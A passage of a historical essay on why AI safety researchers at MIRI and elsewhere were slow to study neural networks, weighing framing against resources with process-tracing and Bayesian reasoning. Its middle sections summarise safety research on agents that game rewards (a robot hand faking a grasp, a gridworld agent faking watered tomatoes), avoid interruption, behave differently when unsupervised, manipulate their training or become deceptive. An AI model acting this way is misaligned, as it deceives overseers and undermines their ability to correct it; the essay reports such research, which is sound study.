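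The staff had changed too. MIRI's *July 2017 Newsletter* reports that Taylor and LaVictoire, two of the agenda's four authors, had left. Four full-time researchers had joined, including Marcello Herreshoff and Sam Eisenstat, who knew machine learning but came to do theory.

### More money, and a different kind of programming

MIRI's money problems eased considerably in 2017, when it received $1.01 million from an investor in the cryptocurrency Ethereum and Open Philanthropy renewed its support with a larger grant, partly to pay research engineers. MIRI spent $1.73 million in 2016. According to its *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), it expected to spend slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020, although some of this was for moving staff during the pandemic.

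At first MIRI tried to hire the people that the resource explanation would predict. In April 2017 it advertised for software engineers to work on projects related to machine learning. In December it planned to hire about ten research staff over two years, most of them engineers. MIRI said in *MIRI 2017 fundraiser and strategy update* (2017) that it was particularly interested in engineers with machine learning experience, and that it was willing to pay excellent applicants whatever salary they needed.

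The first two engineers had other backgrounds. Jesse Liptrap had a doctorate in mathematics and had worked on Google's Knowledge Graph, a database of facts. Nick Tarleton had been the lead architect at a search company. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) names another recruit, Edward Kmett, a noted developer in the programming language Haskell. By the end of 2019 MIRI had hired eight of the ten.

Most of the new work had little to do with neural networks. In November 2018, Nate Soares announced that MIRI was looking for an alternative to gradient descent, the usual way of training networks. He wanted it to be as widely applicable but much easier to understand and aim. MIRI's engineers wrote much of their code in Haskell, which suits people who like to reason about programs mathematically, and they often judged their work by whether a program passed the language's consistency checks or whether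 they had a proof. Soares didn't expect their methods to classify pictures of cats any time soon. He wrote that MIRI was "not particularly focused on deep neural networks", and applicants no longer needed a background in machine learning.

The basic idea also predated the larger budget. Soares credited Benya Fallenstein, one of MIRI's theorists, with starting a predecessor of this research about three years earlier, before MIRI announced its machine learning agenda. The larger budget let MIRI hire programmers to pursue the idea.

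MIRI's leaders were following progress in AI. MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* (2017) reports that senior staff had come to expect general AI sooner than they had before. Christiano had treated an early arrival as a reason to work on existing methods, but Soares thought a general AI built with those methods would be too opaque to align.

Soares feared that gradient descent would produce a system whose internal goals differed from the ones it was trained to pursue. He compared this to evolution, which selected people for passing on their genes, yet people play video games and use birth control. His argument was about trained networks and didn't depend on a programmer writing down a utility function. So by 2018 MIRI's director was thinking about how training gives an AI its goals, the question researchers had supposedly missed because of the old picture, and he still didn't want to experiment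 on ordinary networks.

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main work. He didn't know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too hard, or the theory was wrong. The project was also moving too slowly, given how soon he thought general AI might arrive. Some staff left, and others tried to rescue parts of the research.

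Even then, MIRI's leaders didn't turn to neural networks. They were just as pessimistic about most of the proposals they had seen from others, and they expected their next projects to differ from what was popular elsewhere.

MIRI's largest project was an attempt to replace gradient descent, but a few people there worked on other things. Evan Hubinger spent much of 2020 comparing 11 proposals for using roughly existing methods to make advanced AI safe, and he mentored a researcher who asked whether gradient descent tends to produce deceptive systems. This work analyzed neural network training but was not experimental. Abram Demski, an agent foundations researcher, wrote an essay called "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions". MIRI evidently employed people who took deep learning seriously and people who questioned the maximizer picture.

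By the end of 2017 MIRI had enough money to hire machine learning engineers. It hired programmers over the next two years, but it didn't gain much experience of training networks and may have lost some when Taylor left. MIRI might have struggled to recruit engineers with that experience at any salary, because they could also have gone to OpenAI or DeepMind, which had better computers and more colleagues to learn from. But MIRI dropped its requirement for machine learning experience within a year, which suggests it didn't badly want such people.

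### Learning from human preferences

Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind had the computers, engineers and know-how from the start. In June 2017 Paul Christiano, Jan Leike and colleagues from both labs published *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. They wanted to train agents to do things that people recognize easily but can't easily define, such as a backflip.

The method was an early form of the one OpenAI later used for ChatGPT, except that a person compared pairs of clips of the agent, each a second or two long, instead of written answers. The network that learns the person's preferences predicts a reward for each moment of a clip. If the total is R₁ for the first clip and R₂ for the second, it expects the person to prefer the first with probability

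e^R₁ ÷ (e^R₁ + e^R₂)

With totals of 2 and 1, the probability is about 73%. If the person chooses the second clip, training changes the network's weights to lower the first total and raise the second.

A simple simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took less than an hour of a person's time. On standard tasks with simulated robots, 700 comparisons worked nearly as well as giving the agent the true score. Atari games took about 5,500 comparisons each, with mixed results. In a racing game, the agent did better than one trained in the ordinary way, because people rewarded it for getting close to overtaking other cars. In Q*bert, it couldn't get past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing. In all these tasks, people judged less than 1% of what the agents did.

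One failure resembled a problem on MIRI's list. A simulated robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to grasp it. Taylor had struggled to say what would count as a solution to the strawberry problem. The robot hand didn't answer that question, but it gave researchers an actual case to work on.

### AI Safety Gridworlds

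In November 2017 Leike and seven colleagues at DeepMind published *AI Safety Gridworlds*, a set of eight simple games in which an agent moves around a small grid.

| Problem | The game |
|---|---|
| Interruption | A person may stop the agent on its way to the goal, unless it presses a button that prevents this |
| Side effects | A box is in the way, and the agent can push it into a corner from which nobody can retrieve it |
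| Absent supervisor | A shortcut brings a penalty only when the supervisor is there |
| Reward gaming | The agent should water tomatoes, but it can also step on a square that makes them all look watered |
| Self-modification | The agent can drink whisky, which makes most of its later moves random |
| Distributional shift | The lava is in a different place after training |
| Adversaries | A friend or an enemy decides which box contains the reward |
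| Safe exploration | The agent must stay out of the water even while it is learning |

The agent receives a reward, and the researchers also keep a performance score hidden from it. The two differ in the first four games. The tomato agent, for example, earns a high reward when the tomatoes look watered, but its performance score improves only when it actually waters them. Leike and his colleagues trained two standard deep reinforcement learning agents, A2C and Rainbow, and neither solved the set of problems satisfactorily.

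It's fair to object that the agents had little chance in the first four games, because nobody had told them what the researchers really wanted. The games are better understood as tests for future methods than as evidence about A2C or Rainbow.

These researchers had access to Google's computers, but the grids they built were no larger than ten squares by ten. The Atari-playing agent of 2013 already handled much more complicated games. Someone who knew how to train it could probably have run a version of these experiments four years earlier, without the new machines. DeepMind provided colleagues who could train agents, and salaries for people who wanted to spend months on questions like these.

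### Why reinforcement learning?

Both experiments were about reinforcement learning agents. Critics later complained that the safety field had put a very large share of its resources into reinforcement learning until fairly recently, which left few people to study the rest of deep learning, including image classifiers and, more importantly, networks that generate text.

The old picture of AI probably influenced this choice in part, since off switches, side effects and self-modifying agents were already standard topics in the theory of maximizers. "AI Safety Gridworlds" turned them into games for neural networks, much as "Concrete Problems" had turned them into exercises for doctoral students.

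Safety researchers at DeepMind and OpenAI would have had good reason to choose reinforcement learning even if they had never heard of a utility function. DeepMind was famous for its Atari player and AlphaGo, and OpenAI worked mainly on reinforcement learning in its early years. After AlphaGo, many people expected deep networks combined with reinforcement learning to lead to general AI. Other kinds of training seemed to need huge numbers of hand-labelled examples, whereas an agent could learn by practising in a simulation.

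The next work by OpenAI's safety researchers fits the second explanation better. The company announced GPT-2 in February 2019, and by September Christiano and several colleagues had published experiments in which they trained versions of it on human preferences. The researchers turned to language models within months of the company doing so. But they kept their method, so they treated a text generator as an agent that earns reward by pleasing people.

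Safety researchers at companies didn't have to study reinforcement learning just because their employers were excited about it. For example, in 2017 Chris Olah, who co-wrote "Concrete Problems", was at Google Brain studying what the parts of an image network respond to. Such work was unusual enough at the time that the critics' complaint about the field as a whole still seems fair.

### Theorists who moved to laboratories

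Leike had been about as immersed in idealized-agent theory as anyone. He took his doctorate at the Australian National University under Marcus Hutter, the inventor of AIXI, and in 2016 he published a paper with MIRI's Taylor and Fallenstein on how ideal reasoners can predict one another. He changed his method at roughly the same time as he moved to DeepMind. The human-preferences experiment came out in 2017, after the move.

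Leike didn't give up theory completely. In 2020 he, Stuart Armstrong and two DeepMind colleagues published a mathematical paper on agents that learn their goals as they go along and can manipulate the process meant to teach them. Leike moved to OpenAI in 2021.

Christiano's views changed before he joined OpenAI. He had written several papers on agent foundations, but by 2015 he was writing about how to train AI on human judgements. In September 2016 MIRI still listed him at the University of California, Berkeley, and that November he still thought his favourite methods were too undeveloped to test. Seven months later, after joining OpenAI, he published the human-preferences experiment. His arguments had already given him reason to study neural networks, but he began practical work only when he had colleagues and computers to do it with.

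In *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that the practical work then took priority over the theory. One of Christiano's main proposals was iterated amplification, in which developers would combine many systems that imitate people to get a more capable but still safe one. Ngo thinks that the theory, whatever its merits, quickly lost its connection with the engineering Christiano and his colleagues were doing. By this account, the laboratory gave Christiano the means to test his ideas, but also drew him towards experiments that suited it.

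Herreshoff did the opposite, leaving Google for MIRI in 2017. People like Leike and Christiano wanted to work at laboratories, and the laboratories wanted to hire them, so their careers don't show what a typical MIRI researcher would have done with the same opportunity.

### The Berkeley centre

The Center for Human-Compatible AI opened in 2016 with a large grant. Its founder, Stuart Russell, was joined by Pieter Abbeel, a leading researcher in deep reinforcement learning, and Anca Dragan, who worked on robots that cooperate with people. They already knew how to train neural networks, but the centre's best-known early work was mostly about formal models of reward.

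Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell published the "off-switch game" in 2016. In it, a robot has a plan but doesn't know whether a person would like it. The robot can carry out the plan, switch itself off, or wait and let the person decide. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the robot thinks there is a 60% chance that the plan is worth 10 to the person and a 40% chance that it is worth −8.

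| What the robot does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Carries out the plan | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−8) = 2.8 |
| Switches itself off | 0 |
| Waits for the person, who knows what the plan is worth | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

The robot does best by leaving the off switch alone, because the person will use it only if the plan is bad. If the robot were certain that the plan was good, waiting would gain it nothing. The argument also depends on the person's judgement. If the person makes the wrong choice 40% of the time, waiting is worth only

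0.6 × 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0.4 × (−8) = 2.32

and the robot would do better to go ahead.

This was a new approach to the shutdown problem that Soares and his colleagues had worked on at MIRI. Soares's group had looked for the right value to give to being switched off. The Berkeley researchers instead made the robot unsure about its own utility function. The robot still maximizes expected utility, and the argument applies whether or not the robot contains a neural network.

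"Inverse Reward Design", a related paper from 2017, had a robot treat the reward function its designer wrote only as evidence of what she wanted. If she had never thought about lava, the robot could avoid it because her reward function didn't cover it. The researchers tested this mainly in small simulated worlds.

Some of this research had begun before the centre opened, so the grant can't have determined all of the centre's first topics. By 2019 students there were training neural networks, again as reinforcement learning agents, to play a cooking game with human partners and to defeat other trained agents by confusing them.

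## Telling framing effects from the other causes

MIRI kept working on theory after it had plenty of money, which suggests that ideas mattered more than resources. But Jan Leike, who had trained as a theorist of idealized agents, was working on neural networks soon after he joined DeepMind, which suggests that resources mattered more. There are few other cases to compare, because before 2015 the field consisted of two organizations and a few individuals.

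The possible causes also changed at about the same time. Between 2015 and 2017 safety researchers gained money, better software, jobs at laboratories and some respectability, and AlphaGo gave them a new reason to take neural networks seriously. A historian could separate these causes with ordinary statistics if there were many AI safety fields, some of which got money without respectability. Because there is only one, historians have to borrow methods that political scientists use to explain single events.

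Jacobs argues in *Process tracing the effects of ideas* that anyone who attributes a choice to an idea must show that people held the idea, that it influenced their choice, and that it came from somewhere other than the circumstances of that choice. The last condition matters here because if MIRI believed in mathematics only because it was cheap, the real explanation would be MIRI's budget.

Jacobs also explains why ideas and incentives are often hard to separate. Voters tend to elect people who agree with them, so a conservative member of the US Congress may vote conservatively out of conviction or to keep her seat. Similarly, in AI safety, MIRI paid its theorists to do theoretical work, which they also believed in, while DeepMind hired people who wanted to train networks.

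### How the causes produce one another

Suppose the picture of AI as a utility maximizer makes safety look like a branch of mathematics, so it attracts mathematicians. Few of them can train a network. Machine learning researchers see little use in their proofs, and funders who ask those researchers for advice give little money. The organization then can't hire engineers, nobody there runs an experiment that might challenge the picture, and the picture survives to attract more mathematicians:

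maximizer picture → mathematicians → few machine learning skills → little support from funders and peers → maximizer picture

Some evidence supports the early links. MIRI recruited mathematicians, and Open Philanthropy counted MIRI's lack of machine learning experience against it. The last link is more speculative.

In this chain, the lack of skills is a mediator, meaning it is part of how the picture has its effect. A historian who tries to isolate that effect by comparing only people who are equally good at training networks might find that the picture made no difference among them. The historian might then conclude that the picture was harmless, when it was the reason so few people had the skills.

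A confounder is a common cause of two things that makes one look like the cause of the other. Yudkowsky's wish for guarantees about how an AI would behave may be an example. It could have drawn him to utility functions, which are easy to reason about, and put him off neural networks, which are opaque. The utility-function framing and the neglect of deep learning would then have occurred together even if the framing had no effect. In that case, a historian should compare people who cared equally about guarantees.

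Measuring the picture's whole effect requires holding confounders constant and letting mediators vary. A lack of skills could be either, since it may have resulted from the picture MIRI held in 2010 and helped to preserve the picture MIRI held in 2014. A list of who had which skills and beliefs can help separate these two roles only if it includes dates.

There may be no single answer to how much of the delay framing caused. The table gives invented delays, in years, under two assumptions about how the obstacles combine.

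| | Neither obstacle | Maximizer picture only | Lack of resources only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each makes the other worse | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Either is enough | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

In the first row, the two obstacles together add five years. When both are present, removing either the picture or the lack of resources shortens the delay by four years, so the two reductions sum to eight. But adding the picture when neither obstacle is present lengthens the delay by only one year. The picture is therefore responsible for one year or four, depending on the comparison. Averaging the two figures gives each obstacle 2.5 years, but that is just a convention for dividing the delay between them.

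In the second row, removing only one obstacle does not shorten the delay. In that case, a large grant in 2013 and a new picture of AI would each have been useless without the other.

More than one of these causes could therefore have contributed. Zaks (2017), in *Relationships Among Rivals (RAR)*, argues that explanations in social science very rarely exclude one another, and that the same evidence can support different conclusions depending on how the explanations are related. *Teaching Process Tracing* (2011) calls two explanations "coincident" if each cause contributes independently, so evidence for one doesn't test the other. For example, proof that machine learning researchers mocked MIRI wouldn't show that the maximizer picture had no effect.

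Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian analysis for process tracing*, suggest rewriting compatible explanations so that only one can be true. For framing and resources, the options would be almost entirely framing, mostly framing, about equal, mostly resources, and almost entirely resources. They admit that "mostly" is hard to define exactly, and that interactions between the causes complicate the method further.

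### Comparing cases

The simplest method is to compare people who differ in one suspected cause but are otherwise alike. The table sorts some of the cases by whether people pictured AI as a maximizer and whether they had resources (money, computers and colleagues who could train networks).

| | Maximizer picture | Another picture, or none |
|---|---|---|
| Few resources | Framing predicts theory. Resources predict theory. MIRI did theory in 2013. | Framing predicts work on networks. Resources predict theory. Christiano wrote about training AI on human judgements in 2015 and 2016, but his experiments came later. |
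| Ample resources | Framing predicts theory. Resources predict work on networks. MIRI did mostly theory after 2017, but Leike trained networks at DeepMind. | Both predict work on networks. The discoverers of adversarial examples in deep networks studied networks. |

The deliberate-choice explanation predicts in all four cells that people work on whatever they think will do the most good, so we can't use the table to test it without more information about what they thought.

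The framing and resource explanations both predict what MIRI did in 2013 and what the researchers who studied adversarial examples did, so those cases don't help to choose between them. The other two combinations of framing and resources are more useful, but their cases are imperfect. After 2017, MIRI had plenty of money but still had few people who could train networks. Leike chose to move to DeepMind, so his views may have changed before his job did. Christiano fits the resource explanation, but he said he waited because his methods were too undeveloped to test.

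The cases that matter most are people who had a different theoretical framing and few resources, and Christiano is the only safety researcher among them. Evidence from outside AI safety is mixed, since Saurous's group at MIT gave up on neural networks and computer vision researchers adopted them. A better test would be a group in 2013 that feared an AI catastrophe, didn't think in terms of maximizers and had no money, but no such group appears in the record.

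Comparisons across fields have a different weakness, which is that the fields may not be similar enough. *Process Tracing and the Problem of Evaluating Causal Relationships Within a Case* (Wang, 2026) describes Runhardt's proposal for cases where nobody can run an experiment. To find out whether foreign insurgents' training camps led to suicide bombings in the Second Chechen War, a researcher would look for similar wars without foreign insurgents, and would have to say what counts as similar enough. By most standards, research on adversarial examples and research on fairness are too unlike AI safety to qualify.

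Comparing people inside one organization avoids some of this. Jacobs describes a study of Soviet and Russian military interventions by Andrew Bennett. The army stood to gain from wars, but officers who had fought in Afghanistan were among the fiercest military opponents of the later war in Chechnya. Their opposition came from what they had learned in Afghanistan, since the interest they shared with other soldiers can't explain it. A historian could likewise compare Leike with DeepMind colleagues who had the same computers but had never studied idealized agents. If they all trained networks but Leike chose different questions, the picture of idealized agents influenced which questions he asked more than whether he did experiments.

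### Hoop tests and smoking guns

Process tracing means looking within a single case for evidence that a suspected cause would have left. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) teaches the method with the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which Holmes investigates the death of a racehorse's trainer.

An explanation must pass a hoop test to remain a candidate, but passing doesn't prove it. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", the suspect Fitzroy Simpson passes one such test because he had a possible murder weapon. He is ruled out by a second test because whoever drugged the stable boy hid the opium in curry, and only a member of the trainer's household could have arranged for curry that night.

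A smoking-gun test works the other way round. Passing it strongly supports an explanation, but failing it does only slight damage. The curry is a smoking gun for the idea that the plot began in the trainer's household. Other clues are what Collier calls straws in the wind, which make an explanation a little more or less plausible. (The killer was the horse.)

Here are some possible tests for the delay:

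| Explanation | What to look for | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of hardware | Useful experiments were unaffordable in 2013 | Hoop | Fails for image networks and simple agents |
| Framing | MIRI had the maximizer picture before 2012, and didn't adopt it because of its budget | Hoop | Passes, since AI research in general already used the picture |
| Framing | Someone at the time dismisses networks because they have no bearing on what a maximizer wants | Smoking gun | Soares came close in 2014 |
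| Deliberate choice | Someone at the time expects machine learning to succeed and gives a reason for working on something else | Smoking gun | Muehlhauser did so in October 2013 |
| Small budget | MIRI drops a planned network experiment because it can't pay for it | Smoking gun | No known example |

Soares thought modern AI had little bearing on MIRI's open problems, but he didn't say that MIRI had chosen those problems because of the maximizer picture. Muehlhauser gave his reason more explicitly, citing the need for guarantees. But he said this nine months after MIRI had published its mathematical course list, so his remark doesn't prove that this was the original reason.

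The strength of a test depends on what one assumes. In the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", Simpson is a timid man suspected of killing a trainer whose skull was shattered. His timidity proves him innocent if a timid man could never have struck such a blow, but it is only weak evidence if a timid man was merely unlikely to. Similarly, the lack of any abandoned experiment at MIRI is strong evidence only if a record of one would probably have survived.

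Jacobs shows when a silence can be good evidence. The German officials who designed the world's first public pension scheme in the 1880s thought of it as a form of insurance. In the records of their private meetings, nobody mentions that a future government might spend the pension fund on something else. Political misuse wiped out the fund within thirty years. The silence is revealing because the records are fairly complete and raising the danger would have helped some of the officials argue their case.

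The framing explanation holds that a picture of AI stops certain questions from occurring to people, so it most needs evidence that nobody asked them. A historian could search the records of MIRI's early meetings for anyone who asked where a trained system would get its goals. If even critics of MIRI's plans never asked, although the question would have strengthened their case, a small budget would be a poor explanation. But few full transcripts are public, so for now failing to find the question would be weak evidence that nobody asked it.

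Another approach is to find when an option disappeared. In Jacobs's study of British pensions, ministers in the 1920s first proposed a scheme with its own fund. Civil servants rejected it because they didn't trust politicians to leave the money alone, and it never came up again. The civil servants had less to gain from elections than the ministers did, so electoral motives are unlikely to explain the rejection.

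MIRI dropped machine learning courses from its recommended reading between 2013 and 2014. But Soares had selected that reading to suit the problems MIRI had already chosen, so the earlier choice of problems was probably the important decision. People may also have avoided suggesting experiments because they expected donors to refuse to fund them.

The kind of theory MIRI produced is also evidence about the cause. Wang argues that different causes of the same general outcome usually produce different details. Mathematicians without computers could still have tried to prove theorems about neural networks, but MIRI worked on logical uncertainty and decision theory, so a lack of equipment and practical skills can't be the whole explanation. The maximizer picture would account for MIRI's choice of subjects, but so would a deliberate decision to leave the theory of deep learning to the many academics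 already studying it.

### A worked example with invented numbers

Bayesian updating gives a rule for how much a piece of evidence should change one's mind. To compare two explanations, A and B, in the light of evidence E:

P(A given E) ÷ P(B given E) = [P(A) ÷ P(B)] × [P(E if A) ÷ P(E if B)]

Fairfield and Charman advise comparing an explanation with specific rivals, because "something else" is too vague to yield predictions. For example, a suspect's glove at a murder scene is stronger evidence against the suspect if the other possible killer is a stranger than if it is a bitter former spouse with access to the suspect's clothes.

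Suppose the main reason MIRI neglected neural networks was its budget, the maximizer picture, or a deliberate choice made for other reasons, each with a starting probability of one third. The evidence is that MIRI still did little with ordinary networks after it became much richer in 2017.

If the budget had been the main reason, that would be surprising, so suppose it had a 10% chance of happening. If the reason was framing or deliberate choice, suppose the chance was 80%. All these numbers are invented. The new probability for the budget is:

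0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.06

The probabilities of framing and deliberate choice each rise to 47%. The evidence favors each of them over the budget explanation by eight to one, but it doesn't help us choose between them because it was equally likely under both.

Suppose a historian looks for a note from before 2012 in which MIRI's leaders give a reason, independent of the maximizer picture, for not working on neural networks. Say the chance of finding one is 40% if the choice was deliberate and 10% otherwise, and that these chances don't depend on what MIRI did later.

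| Main reason | At the start | After MIRI's later theory | If the note also turns up | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | 33% | 6% | 2% | 7% |
| Framing | 33% | 47% | 20% | 56% |
| Deliberate choice | 33% | 47% | 78% | 37% |

The closest thing to such a note is Yudkowsky's 2008 complaint that neural networks were opaque. It is weaker evidence than the imaginary note because someone who pictured AI as a maximizer could easily have made the same complaint.

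Fairfield and Charman measure the strength of evidence in decibels, like sound:

10 × log₁₀(8) ≈ 9 decibels

A difference of 9 decibels is easy to hear, but they suggest treating evidence as decisive only at about 30 decibels, or odds of a thousand to one. In sound, 30 decibels is the difference between a quiet bedroom and a conversation.

They also warn that such probabilities are partly arbitrary, and that the calculation is often most useful for showing where people disagree. Someone who thinks MIRI couldn't have hired machine learning engineers at any salary might raise the 10% to 50%. Updating on MIRI's later theory would then give the budget a probability of 24% and the other two causes 38% each. The two sides could argue about the fairly specific question of how hard it was to hire engineers in 2017.

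### Framing or deliberate choice?

MIRI's growth doesn't show whether framing or deliberate choice kept it working on theory, because both explanations are about what people believed. Jacobs describes a study in which Judith Goldstein showed that the United States kept cutting tariffs after the Second World War, even as its trade position worsened and industries lobbied for protection. A policy that stays the same while the incentives change is probably based on a belief. MIRI stuck to theory while its budget more than quadrupled, so its focus was probably based on a belief too.

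A better test is whether people gave their reasons before they made the decision. MIRI's argument that other people were already studying networks fails this test because MIRI made it after choosing mathematics. Yudkowsky published his objection that networks were opaque four years before AlexNet, but by then he had been working on his decision theory for about three years. His objection can therefore more easily explain why MIRI didn't change direction in 2012 than why it started with mathematics.

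If the maximizer picture was keeping researchers away from neural networks, those who gave it up should have become more interested in them. By 2018 Soares was worrying about how training gives an AI its goals, and in 2020 Abram Demski argued against utility functions. But both continued with other kinds of research. That counts against framing as an explanation of MIRI's later years, although an organization's staff and habits can outlast the ideas that produced them.

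MIRI attributed its 2016 machine learning agenda to recent progress in deep learning, as one would expect if it had earlier doubted that deep learning would get very far.

Jacobs cautions that claims about learning are hard to test, because few theories specify how much contrary evidence people need before they reconsider. British policymakers held on to Keynesian economics through years of failure in the 1970s before replacing it. Unless a historian decides beforehand how much progress in deep learning should have changed minds at MIRI, almost any date for that change will seem to fit the theory.

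Framing and deliberate choice may also be parts of one explanation. If picturing AI as a maximizer led Soares to look for problems that unlimited computing power wouldn't solve, then the framing contributed to the neglect through his choice, and it is a mistake to ask which of the two was the cause. Finding people who chose problems in the same way but had a different picture of AI would help test this.

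### Records that would help

Most of the evidence so far comes from what organizations chose to publish and what their critics remember. Four other kinds of record would be more useful:

| Record | What it could show | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and posts from 2005 to 2020, coded by year, method and picture of AI | Whether authors changed their picture before they changed their method | Much of the field's thinking never became a paper |
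| Rejected grant applications | Whether anyone proposed experiments on networks and was refused money | Applicants may have proposed only what they expected funders to like |
| Hiring records, including rejected candidates and refused offers | Whether MIRI wanted machine learning engineers and couldn't get them | Such records are private, and people who never applied don't appear in them |
| Interviews, especially with people who left or never joined | Whether they considered working on networks, and what stopped them | Memory, and the wish to look wise |

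Two people should independently classify each paper by whether the AI in it has a fixed utility function, learns its goals, or has no goals at all. They should not know who wrote the paper, because someone who sees Yudkowsky's name may expect to find a maximizer. Riedel and Deibel's bibliography would be a good starting list of papers, but its coverage before 2016 is incomplete.

Historians should also collect records from outside MIRI. According to Jacobs, researchers who study only the cases where ideas are most likely to matter will overestimate how much ideas matter in general. MIRI is one of those cases because it was more committed to theory than most of the field.

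Hindsight is a problem for every kind of evidence. Anyone who has used a modern chatbot may find it hard to imagine looking at AlexNet in 2012 and seeing only a program that labelled photographs. Historians can reduce this problem by reading documents in chronological order and writing down what a reasonable person would have predicted at each date before looking at what happened next.

Interviews and memoirs have a further bias. Jacobs observes that politicians exaggerate their principled motives and play down their selfish ones, both at the time and in later recollections, so historians who rely on their accounts will tend to overrate ideas. Safety researchers also have reputations to protect and may prefer explanations that protect them, though those explanations could still be true. A theorist may say that MIRI made a considered choice, while someone who moved to a company may say that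 nobody could have done useful experiments before there were good language models.

Fairfield and Charman recommend treating the testimony itself as the evidence. When a former researcher says "we thought about neural networks and decided against them", the historian should ask how likely the person would be to say this if it were true and if it were false. If a proud person would say it in either case, it is almost no evidence that the claim is true. An email from 2013 with the same words would be much stronger evidence.

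When two people tell the same story, one may have got it from the other, so their accounts aren't necessarily twice the evidence. This is a serious risk in a field where most people read the same few websites. Interviewers should ask people for their old emails and notes before asking what they remember, and find out whether they have read the published histories.
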